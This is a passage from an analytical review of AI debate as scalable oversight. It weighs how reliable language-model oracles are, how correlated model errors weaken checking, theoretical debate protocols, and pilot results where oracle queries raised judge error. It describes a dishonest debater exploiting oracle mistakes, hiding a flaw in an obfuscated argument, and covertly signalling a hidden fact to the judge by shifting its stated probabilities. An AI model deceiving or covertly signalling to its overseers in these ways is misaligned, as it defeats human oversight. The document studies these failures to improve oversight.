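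Accuracy in a two-way choice overstates how many questions a direct query resolves, because a judge that guesses every time is right half the time. If a judge can answer a share *r* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is *a* = *r* + (1 − *r*)/2, which gives *r* = 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 80% then means that the judge can answer 60% of the questions without guessing. Kenton and colleagues also paired each correct answer in their multiple-choice datasets with a randomly chosen wrong one, which is probably easier to dismiss than one written to be plausible.

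Both measures need an answer key, which prediction markets lack. Their contracts pay out if an event occurs, so somebody has to decide afterwards whether it did. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested language models in that role on 1,189 questions with known outcomes from the exchange Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a third that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the thesis's methods and GPT-4o in its results. For each question, all three received the same packet of up to ten web sources and answered yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1. Their majority vote was right on 82.93% of the questions, but its accuracy varied widely with the level of agreement and confidence.

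| Votes | Average confidence | Questions | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| unanimous | high | 563 | 97.87% |
| unanimous | low | 415 | 75.42% |
| split 2–1 | high | 46 | 56.52% |
| split 2–1 | low | 165 | 58.18% |

A rule that accepts only unanimous, confident answers would settle 47.4% of the questions with 97.87% accuracy and leave the rest to people. Anyone running the system could apply this rule, because the votes and confidences are visible before the outcome is known. They could not use the class "full" this way, because assigning it requires knowing the correct answer.

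The closest equivalent for a document oracle would be to accept an answer whenever the oracle affirms it and denies its rival. On Marcellino's questions, this rule would give the right answer on the 6 questions in the class "full". Its reliability depends on how many of the 59 questions in the class "none" have the oracle affirming the wrong answer and denying the right one, which can't be determined from the counts. With one such question, the rule would be right 6 times out of 7. With six, it would be right only half the time. So the 5.7% and the 47.4% measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show that one kind of question is easier to settle than the other.

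Kota's figure may also be somewhat optimistic. The cutoff between high and low confidence, 0.91, is the median of the same data, so the rule was not tested on new questions. The 1,189 questions also come from only 703 separate markets, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,189.

Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and reconsider, and accuracy fell to 76.11%. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models talking others out of correct answers, but too few answers changed to explain it. The models changed 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, while the version with discussion got about 80 fewer questions right than the independent vote. Most of the shortfall must have existed in the first round, before any model had seen another's reasoning. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that discussion does worse than asking each model directly.

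Agreement between models doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. By Kota's figures, the majority vote was wrong on 203 questions and unanimous on 114 of them. One of these was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. The ten sources named confirmed hosts but didn't mention him, and all three models answered no, although he did host. They could not answer that the sources left the matter open, so they treated a missing mention as a denial. Since 59% of the questions resolved to no, doing this would often have produced the right answer for a bad reason. Kota proposes letting the models abstain.

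## When the oracle affirms a wrong answer

Four kinds of oracle reply can mislead a judge, and one of them involves no mistake by the oracle. The oracle might falsely affirm a claim. On the Keth Blockade question, for example, it might reply "yes" when the judge asks whether the Blockade weakened the Compact against the Confederacy, which directly supports the dishonest debater. The oracle might also reply "no" to something true. If the judge asked whether iron output ever exceeded the old bronze output and the oracle overlooked the production figures, the honest debater would seem to have invented a fact that is in the text.

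The judge might also ask whether the Compact lost its supply of eastern tin, and receive a correct "yes". But the Compact lost the tin whichever state came out ahead, so the reply has almost no bearing on the question. If the judge then favours the side that brought up the tin, the oracle is not at fault. In the last case, the oracle says "yes" to a compound claim that the text supports only in part. The prepared wrong answer combines the lost tin, the costly substitute and the Confederacy's control of the passes with the verdict that the Compact ended up weaker. An oracle that finds most of this in the text may affirm all of it. This is also a false affirmation, but its cause and remedy are different.

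A small qualifier in a query can be enough to produce a wrong "no". When asked in the pilot whether the Directorate had paid its penalty "without dispute", the oracle answered "no", but the text didn't mention a dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed". A judge could take the "no" to mean that somebody disputed the payment, or that the Directorate never paid. The text supports neither reading, and the honest debater loses credit for a payment that was made.

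Maiorino doesn't report how many of the 106 wrong answers the oracle affirmed, and the number can't be derived from the class counts. How much a false affirmation matters also depends on how much weight the judge should give a single reply, which can be calculated.

### What one reply is worth

Suppose the judge asks whether the text supports a particular answer. Let *s* be the probability that the oracle replies "yes" if that answer is correct, and *f* the probability that it replies "yes" if that answer is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

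odds after a "yes" = odds before × *s*/*f*.

If an oracle affirms 60% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, its "yes" multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 6. If it affirms every answer, *s* = *f* = 1 and its "yes" leaves the odds unchanged. Each of the other replies also multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability when the answer is correct to its probability when the answer is wrong.

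Suppose a judge has read a debate and puts the odds at 22 to 1 (about 96%) in favour of the honest side. The judge asks about the other side's answer, and the oracle with the invented rates above replies "yes". That reply is six times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong, so the odds fall to 22/6, or about 3.7 to 1. The judge should now be less sure, at 79%, but should still choose the honest side. Over many such cases, a judge who kept to the original verdict would be wrong 21% of the time, compared with 79% for one who followed the oracle.

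Those starting odds are realistic. In Maiorino's final experiment, judges with no queries erred on 4.34% of questions, or 22 correct verdicts for every wrong one. A calibrated judge (one whose probabilities match how often it is right) that starts at 22 to 1 changes its verdict only if the oracle's reply favors the other answer by more than 22 to 1. If no reply is that strong, one query cannot improve this judge's verdicts, though it can make the judge's confidence more accurate. A judge that overrates the reply can still abandon a correct verdict.

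Error rates varied widely between judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 erred on 21% of the questions, which is odds of about 3.8 to 1 that it was right. For a judge with those odds, the same reply would shift them to 1.6 to 1 in favor of the other side. The other six judges erred on between 0.2% and 2.9%. Each judge's odds will also vary by question, and queries are most useful where the debate has left the judge close to even odds.

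Most queries concern a fact in someone's argument, and these are worth less than queries about an answer. Let *h* be the probability that the fact is true if the honest side is right, and *l* the probability that it is true if the honest side is wrong. With *s* and *f* now describing the oracle's replies about the fact, a "yes" multiplies the honest side's odds by

(*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*) / (*ls* + (1 − *l*)*f*).

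For a fairly reliable oracle, with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and a fact with *h* = 0.8 and *l* = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.74/0.50, or about 1.5. Even a perfect oracle would raise it only to 1.6. For the lost tin, *h* and *l* are equal, so the multiplier is exactly 1. The oracle's "yes" multiplies the odds that the fact is true by 9, but a judge who applies that 9 to the side that stated the fact will overreact badly.

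### How well models check a claim against a document

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) provides recent values for *s* and *f*, though on other texts. Hobbs and Hinson tested a fact-checking system, which their company sells, on a benchmark of 29,320 claims, each paired with a document and a human label. The system uses three unnamed commercial models, called readers. Readers A and B are fast models that answer closed questions with a probability, and Reader C is a general-purpose frontier model. Hobbs and Hinson also scored each reader alone, with C scored on a sample of 2,992 claims. The last two columns of the table convert their rates into odds.

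| Reader | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Weight of a "yes" | Weight of a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.1% | 66.6% | 2.7 to 1 | 6.1 to 1 |
| B | 88.4% | 66.3% | 2.6 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| C (sample) | 79.7% | 79.5% | 3.9 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| A, news summaries only | 97.4% | 36.8% | 1.5 to 1 | 14 to 1 |

None of these replies should overturn a lead of 22 to 1. A "yes" from either fast reader is weak evidence, because they accept about a third of the claims the document doesn't support. A "no" from either is stronger evidence, about as strong as the reply in the invented example.

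The news summaries are the closest example of the problem of compound claims. Each summary has several sentences, and the unsupported summaries are mostly right with one wrong detail, such as a wrong quantity or two sides swapped. Reader A rejected only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. A judge who put a whole prepared answer to an oracle like Reader A would learn very little from a "yes".

Reader A's balanced accuracy, the average of its two rates, was also lower on longer documents. It was 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.2% on those of 400 to 799 words, probably the length of a one-page world description. The mix of datasets differs between those groups, so length may not explain all of the drop.

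These readers could answer only "yes" or "no", so their "no" covers both claims the source contradicts and claims it doesn't address. An oracle that can also answer "not addressed" should have a more informative "no". The benchmark's unsupported claims are mostly accidental errors by models, whereas Marcellino's wrong answers are meant to be plausible. The test labels are also public, so the readers may have seen some of them in training.

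### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

A model can reach a high overall accuracy by accepting nearly everything, if most of what it sees is right. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With *f* at 75% or more, a "yes" can't be worth more than 1.33 to 1, whatever *s* is. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). The models had to work out what a student's code did and what the student had intended, which is harder than looking something up on a page, so a document oracle should do better.

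The wording of the query can instead make the oracle more likely to reject an answer. People in surveys tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this tendency using questions about legal texts. In English, changing a neutral choice ("valid or void?") into a yes/no question ("is this clause valid?") made every model reject the named option more often. Llama 3.3 70B, the pilot's oracle, rejected it 48% of the time under the neutral wording and 63% under the yes/no wording.

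Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", because most of them also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which answered "yes" 92% of the time when asked whether it disagreed with a statement. It therefore seems to tend to reject statements, whether that takes a "yes" or a "no". If this tendency carries over to invented continents, the pilot's query form would have produced fewer false affirmations and more denials of true claims than a neutral wording.

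Braun's results are compatible with those of Jain and colleagues, since a model can accept most claims but accept fewer when the question takes a yes/no form. But Braun's results make it risky to assume that oracle errors mostly favour the claim the judge asks about. An experimenter can estimate *s* and *f* for the actual oracle by testing the fixed wording on claims with known labels.

### Mistakes that the oracle shares with a debater

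In the pilot, the debaters and the oracle were copies of one model reading the same page. In Maiorino's final experiment, they were different models from one family. Claude Sonnet 5.5 argued the honest side, Claude Fable 5.1 argued the dishonest side, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered the queries.

How often the oracle affirms a false claim depends on where the claim came from. A dishonest debater may invent a claim that it could tell the page doesn't support, and a copy of the same model with no side to defend will often catch the invention. Or the debater may have misread the page, in which case the copy is likely to misread it in the same way and affirm the claim. Suppose an oracle affirms 10% of invented claims and 70% of those that result from misreading. If the dishonest debater's false claims are split evenly between the two kinds, the oracle affirms 40% of them (*f*). If it also affirms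 90% of true claims (*s*), a "yes" multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 2.25. An experimenter who had tested the oracle only on invented claims would have put that factor at 9. A shared misreading can also help the honest debater, but the dishonest one usually needs false claims more.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong option. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, as did sharing a base architecture. Two Llama models, one of them built on the other's language model, chose the same wrong option on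 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own developer, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An oracle that affirms a debater's misreading fails in the same way. *When does debate help a weak judge?* raises a similar concern about its own experiments, in which the judge and critic always came from the same model family.

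Using another developer's model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting involves more guesswork than reading a page, so the correlation for document oracles may be quite different.

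### What the remedies repair and what they cost

Asking about both answers reveals whether the oracle affirms both, and a "yes" to one with a "no" to the other is stronger evidence than a single reply. At Reader A's rates, that split would be worth 2.7 × 6.1, or about 16 to 1, if the errors were independent, which is still short of 22 to 1. The second query uses up a budget of two, and the method doesn't protect against inverted replies.

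The judge could save a query by naming both answers in one question and asking which the text supports better. Braun's neutral wording has this form, and it removes any advantage or disadvantage an answer gets from being the only one named. But it turns the oracle from a checker of claims into a second judge. An experimenter who wants to study the debate would have good reason to forbid such questions, as Maiorino tried to forbid direct-answer queries in his final experiment.

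Splitting a compound claim into parts fixes the "yes" that covers too much and the kind of "no" that the Directorate query produced. The judge would ask separately whether the Directorate paid the penalty and whether anyone disputed it. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which checks claims part by part, rejected 33 of the 57 unsupported news summaries, while Reader A on its own rejected 21. They examined 15 verdicts on news summaries that the system got right and Reader A got wrong, and 8 of them depended on reading one sentence at a time. The system also combines several readers, so splitting doesn't account for the whole gain.

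The system also wrongly rejected more claims than Reader A did. On a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, it accepted 71% of the supported claims, while Reader A accepted 88%. AI agents, not people, reviewed a sample of its errors there, and their review suggested that it was often too strict, rejecting claims because they were paraphrased, even fairly, or because a trivial detail was missing. A judge who splits claims should expect some wrongful rejections and shouldn't require a "yes" for every part.

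The bigger obstacle in a debate is the query budget. The correct answer on the Blockade makes about seven claims, so checking each one separately would take more queries than the largest budget in Maiorino's final experiment (six) and all but the largest in the pilot. The oracle could instead split the answer itself and return a verdict on each claim in reply to one query. With three possible verdicts per claim, that reply could carry up to 11 bits of information (7 × log₂ 3) instead of 1.58, and the query budget would no longer measure how much the judge had learned.

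Requiring the oracle to quote the passage behind a "yes" needs no additional queries. A program can catch invented quotations by checking them against the text, as the tool in the experiment by Khan and colleagues did. The judge must still decide whether the passage supports the claim, but some errors become easier to see. If the oracle had quoted a passage recording that the Directorate paid 200 units of iron, with nothing about a dispute, the judge would have seen which part of the claim the text confirmed. Quotations help less when the answer is "no", since the oracle can't quote a passage that isn't there, or when a conclusion draws on several paragraphs. They also reveal more of the document. On a page of 3,000 characters, one 250-character quotation shows the judge about 8% of the text, so the experimenter would have to limit the length of quotations as well as the number of queries.

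A second oracle corrects errors that only the first one makes. We can calculate how much it adds from Kota's test of three models on prediction-market questions, in which all three read the same sources. DeepSeek V3 was right on 82.4% of the questions, or odds of 4.7 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B was wrong on 19% of all questions but on 77% of those that DeepSeek got wrong, so when the two agreed, the odds that they were right were only 5.7 to 1. If their errors had been independent, the odds would have been about 20 to 1. Llama's errors overlapped less with those of the OpenAI model, and when those two agreed, the odds were 6.7 to 1.

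Adding more models of the same kind helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), votes in juries of Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes carried about as much information as one. In juries of MiniMax models, where the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71, five votes carried about as much information as 1.3 independent votes. A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

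Anyone who uses two oracles also needs a rule for when they disagree, and the rule determines which errors remain. Hobbs and Hinson count evidence against a claim only if two readers agree on it. Compared with Reader C alone, their system accepted 2.7 points more of the supported claims but rejected 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones, so it denied fewer true claims but protected less against false affirmations. Jain and colleagues made the opposite tradeoff by letting any 4 of their 14 models veto a piece of feedback. The group then rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback, up from 19.2% under a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. They needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

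If each consultation counts as a query, a second oracle halves the number of claims that a judge can check. A judge can save queries by consulting the second oracle only when the first reply would change the verdict. Hobbs and Hinson use a similar rule with their readers, calling on the slower Reader C unless A and B both find the claim supported with high confidence. This rule settled 20% of the claims without Reader C, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. Since 78% of the benchmark's claims were supported, a confident "yes" from both readers multiplied the odds that a claim was supported by roughly 22. An oracle that reported its confidence might therefore help a judge more than a second oracle would, though it would also release more information per query.

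None of these measures removes an error that every available model makes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses the corresponding problem in human judgement and looks for debate protocols that can tolerate some wrong replies.

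## Why a few queries can be enough in theory

Direct queries fully resolve only 6 of Marcellino's 106 questions. According to theoretical work on debate, though, a judge can decide very hard questions with a handful of queries, sometimes just one. Both can be true because, in the theory, the debaters first narrow their disagreement to one small claim, and the judge asks about that claim instead of the answer. One query may then be enough even for a question that no number of direct queries would resolve.

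### Narrowing a dispute to one letter

Suppose a council receives eight letters and wants to know whether more than half of them are complaints. An oracle can judge one letter at a time, replying 1 for a complaint and 0 for anything else. Its replies would be 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. That makes four complaints, so the answer is no. A judge working alone would have to ask about all eight letters.

Alice, the dishonest debater, answers yes and has to write down a running count.

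| After letter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Alice's count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Alice's count is wrong in three places because of a single wrong step, at letter 6. Her step from 4 to 5 at letter 7 is correct, since letter 7 is a complaint. Bob, the honest debater, points to letter 6. The judge reads Alice's counts before and after it (3 and 4), sees that she treated it as a complaint, and asks the oracle whether it is one. The oracle replies 0, so Alice loses. The judge has settled the debate with one query, without learning how many complaints there were.

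This works because a false total must come from at least one false step. If Alice had told the truth, any step Bob pointed to would have passed the check.

The debaters can also find the step without writing out the whole count. Alice gives the count after letter 4, which is 3. Bob accepts it, so the dispute must be about the second half, where Alice's count goes from 3 to 5. Alice then gives 4 as the count after letter 6, and Bob disputes the count over letters 5 and 6. Alice gives 3 as the count after letter 5, and Bob accepts it, so only letter 6 is still in dispute. Eight letters take three rounds of halving. A million letters would take 20, and the judge would still make only one query.

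If this oracle confirmed only statements about single letters, one well-chosen query would still decide the debate, even though the oracle would reply "not addressed" to both direct queries and the question would be in the class "none".

### How few queries the theorems require

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a general version of this result for any yes-or-no question that a fixed procedure can answer in *T* steps, some of which consult human judgement. One debater writes out every step of the procedure, the other points to an alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The number of queries to human judgement does not grow with *T*.

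"Doubly efficient" refers to the work of both the debaters and the judge. If answering the question takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T*, which is only slightly more. The judge needs on the order of *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a query. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the original 2018 proposal, the honest debater might have needed unlimited power too.

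Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the motivating example of a language model that drafts a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Under their protocol, a human rater would read a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract was. The protocol requires an argument that people could in principle check by reading all of it. The debaters must also predict accurately what a person would say about any step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

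In *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count bits instead of human judgements. The debate query complexity of a function *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits of the input and the transcript that a judge must read to reach the right verdict, whichever debater is dishonest. The debaters are all-powerful, and the definition sets no limit on the length of the transcript. The main theorem is

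PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)},

where *n* is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in *n*, plus a hint of polynomial length that depends only on *n*. These are also the problems that debate can decide efficiently. According to the theorem, the judge can decide every one of them by reading some constant multiple of log *n* bits, and no problem outside the class has this property. There is little room for improvement, since a function that depends on every bit of its input needs at least log *n*.

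A second result gives an exact number. If a circuit of *s* logic gates computes *f*, then

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts them all or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes log₂ *s* bits for a circuit of *s* gates, and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take three more. For a circuit of 1,000,000 gates, log₂ *s* is about 19.9, so Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate and the judge reads 23 bits in all.

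Brown-Cohen and colleagues also write that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is too low as a general figure, because 20 is the minimum for a function that uses the whole input. The upper bound is a multiple of 20 that depends on the problem. If checking the debate took a circuit of *n*³ gates, or 10¹⁸ for this input, the same formula would give 63 bits, which is still very few.

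The 23 bits are not comparable with the query budgets in the experiments. Twenty of them only show the judge where to look, whereas Marcellino's judges could read the entire transcript without using up queries. His budgets correspond more closely to the constant number of human judgements in the 2023 theorem. The 2026 results involve no human judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how adding it would change the count.

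### When the oracle errs or answers at random

Narrowing makes the verdict depend on a single reply. If the oracle mistakes letter 6 for a complaint, Alice wins. Alice also chooses which letter to lie about, so the risk is higher than the oracle's average error rate. Suppose the oracle has a 10% chance of misjudging each letter that is not a complaint, independently of the others. The chance that it would accept at least one of them as a complaint is 34% with four such letters and 88% with 20. A dishonest debater that can predict the oracle's mistakes will lie about a letter the oracle will misjudge, and a debater that is a copy of the oracle's model may predict those mistakes well.

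Some errors are random, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. The 2023 paper includes a theorem for an oracle with such randomness, in which each query has a fixed probability of a "yes" and repeated queries get independent replies. Alice states this probability for each step. The two debaters then jointly generate a random number that neither controls, and this number determines the step's outcome. If Bob objects to a stated probability, the judge repeats the query many times and compares the share of "yes" replies with Alice's figure.

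Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. When Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The theorem assumes that the computation is *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if no reply's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by no more than *K*δ. The judge then needs on the order of *K*² queries, however long the computation is, and the correct side wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that probability.

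A constant can still be very large. In the published protocol, the judge draws 192*d*² × ln 100 replies, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. For *K* = 1, this is about 20 million replies to one question. A more efficient test could surely use fewer, but the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. Even estimating a probability to within 1/600 at 95% confidence takes about 350,000 replies.

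Repeating a query doesn't correct systematic mistakes. An oracle that misreads a passage the same way every time will give the same wrong reply even if it is queried 20 million times. Under the theorem, this is not an error, because the oracle's own probabilities define the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some queries.

One defence is to rely only on computations whose result stays the same even if a few replies are wrong. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation ε-robust if its output doesn't change when at most a share ε of the oracle's replies change. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 letters are complaints, and the question is whether more than half are. At least 200 replies would have to change to alter the answer, so the computation tolerates errors in 19.9% of replies, while the count of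 four out of eight tolerates none.

Chen and colleagues use robustness to remove the need for a second debater. In one of their protocols, a single model, the prover, commits cryptographically to a complete list of oracle replies, so it can't change them later. It then proves that the claimed result follows from the list, and the judge checks a random sample of entries against the oracle. If the result is false, more than a share ε of the entries must be wrong, so the judge needs on the order of 1/ε checks. For ε = 5%, 59 checks leave less than a 5% chance that the judge finds no wrong entry.

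An oracle's mistakes use up part of this margin. If none of the queries depends on earlier replies and the oracle is wrong on 1% of them, a computation that tolerates 5% wrong answers can tolerate lies about another 4%. The judge would then need 74 checks instead of 59. This is the closest the theory comes to handling false affirmations, and it works only for questions with plenty of spare evidence.

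*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that saves the prover's state and restores it before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. Guan and colleagues tested the method on circuits that consult an image classifier up to 67 million times. The judge made a median of about 76 queries, with at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of accepting a false result. If all 76 were random checks, each would need about a 31% chance of catching a lie to reach that bound, so the circuits were probably far more robust than most arguments. The method fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

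Single-prover protocols can't handle fragile computations in general, because the judge would have to check every reply. Debate can handle them, but it needs two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic.

Even when the verdict is correct, a debater has some freedom over what else it conveys. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debater that truthfully shows a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. In their September 2026 analysis of the random-oracle protocol, Alice shifts every stated probability slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact. At *K* = 1, a shift of less than 1/2400 hardly changes who wins. The leaked information grows with the square of the shift times the number of steps, so it would become substantial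 after roughly six million steps.

Their remedy lets Bob challenge a run of steps in which Alice's figures all err in the same direction. Checking the average over 100 steps can detect a shift one-tenth the size of the smallest detectable in a single step, but the judge must examine all 100. Holland and colleagues assume throughout that the oracle's replies are reliable, so their result concerns what a judge learns from an honest debate and does not protect against a mistaken oracle.

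### What free-text debate may lack

The council's question comes with a rule for turning eight judgements into a verdict: the verdict is yes if they add up to more than four. The recursive protocols all need a rule like this. Li and colleagues call it an aggregator, a simple procedure that everyone accepts before the debate begins. The Keth Blockade question has no aggregator, because nothing determines how much extra iron makes up for the lost tin.

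The sample debate on that question narrowed the dispute, but only to whether the iron figure was misleading because it left out costs. A document oracle could well reply "not addressed", whereas a person, whose judgement the theory's oracle represents, could give an opinion. Replacing the person with a model that reports what a page supports removes the opinions needed to settle how much a fact matters.

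In the theory, debaters also cannot change what they have already claimed. For example, Alice cannot revise the count after letter 5 once Bob has challenged letter 6. Cross-examination extends this rule to claims that nobody has written down. A debater or the judge questions a separate copy of a debater that hasn't seen the rest of the exchange, so a liar's copies may contradict each other. In a free-text debate, by contrast, a debater can concede a fact, reinterpret it and continue without penalty.

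In the theory, the judge only has to check the step Bob names, but Marcellino's judges had to choose what to ask. A query about letter 3 would not have helped the council's judge, and whether real judges ask about the disputed claim is an empirical question.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The most serious objection to the theory is that the honest debater may be unable to find the false step. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. In the standard example, a number several hundred digits long is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor.

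A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But there is no known fast way to find the factors, so Bob can't tell which claim to attack. If one of the ten ranges contains a factor, Bob has a one in ten chance of picking it. If Alice divides that range into ten, and then does so once more, his chance of picking the right range all three times is one in a thousand. The judge could easily check the final claim, but it will almost never be a false one.

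Debate query complexity avoids the problem by assuming all-powerful debaters, who could factor the number. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by making Alice write out every step of the argument so that Bob can check each one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that, for a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works. In the prime number example, Alice would have to list more divisions than any computer could perform.

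In prover-estimator debate, the protocol introduced in that paper, Alice still breaks the claim into parts, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and human judgement settles the last one. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right.

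Hiding a flaw from both sides no longer helps Alice. Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, and her reward shrinks with it. Alice can win only if she knows something that Bob's estimates don't account for.

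This reply assumes that an honest Alice can answer every part of the argument correctly and can find a stable way to divide it up. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. Without this condition, Bob could defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on many parts at once. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability that had affected the main theorem. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the debate can still reward the wrong side on a particular one.

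In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for every individual question. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a topic support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice asserts that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 assertions are lies. Even without knowing which assertions are lies, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and catch Alice about a quarter of the time.

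If Alice asserts that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the outcome, and Bob's chance of exposing it falls to 1 in 50. Li and colleagues let Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses.

Bob's chance of success shrinks when the parts need further debate. If he has a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, he reaches a lie in 1 debate out of 64 on average. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would give him a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. That is far more than a single judgement, but far fewer than the 970,299 claims (99³) at the bottom of the argument. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

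Both protocols reject some true answers. Alice would lose with 50 papers out of 99 even if all 50 supported the claim. On the Blockade question, an honest debater would have to show that the Compact still comes out ahead if one of the supporting facts is weaker than it seems. If the verdict depends entirely on how much toll revenue the Confederacy lost, the honest debater could be right about every fact and still lose.

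## What a few queries did to judges in experiments

In the experiments on fictional worlds, judges allowed one or two oracle queries made more mistakes than judges allowed none. The difference was about seven percentage points in Marcellino's pilot. The estimate halved after Maiorino repaired the code, and it fell below one point in the last experiment, which used much stronger models. A flaw in that experiment makes even this small difference uncertain.

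### The pilot

Marcellino ran the pilot in April 2026. He recorded how often the dishonest debater won, which is the same thing as judge error.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not run |

Each figure for up to five queries covers 318 verdicts. The larger judge made 6 mistakes without the oracle, 28 with one query and 30 with two. It had no prior information about the invented continents, so its 98% success rate without queries came entirely from the arguments and the two answers.

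Error fell again at five queries, and the larger judge made no mistakes with twenty. That result covers only 39 transcripts, though, and a judge with a true error rate of 7% would get all 39 right about 6% of the time. The smaller judge has no twenty-query result because long series of queries overflowed its context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

Marcellino then read the transcripts of debates that a judge had decided correctly without the oracle but incorrectly with it. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the oracle had denied a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater. In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge had checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and sided with that debater.

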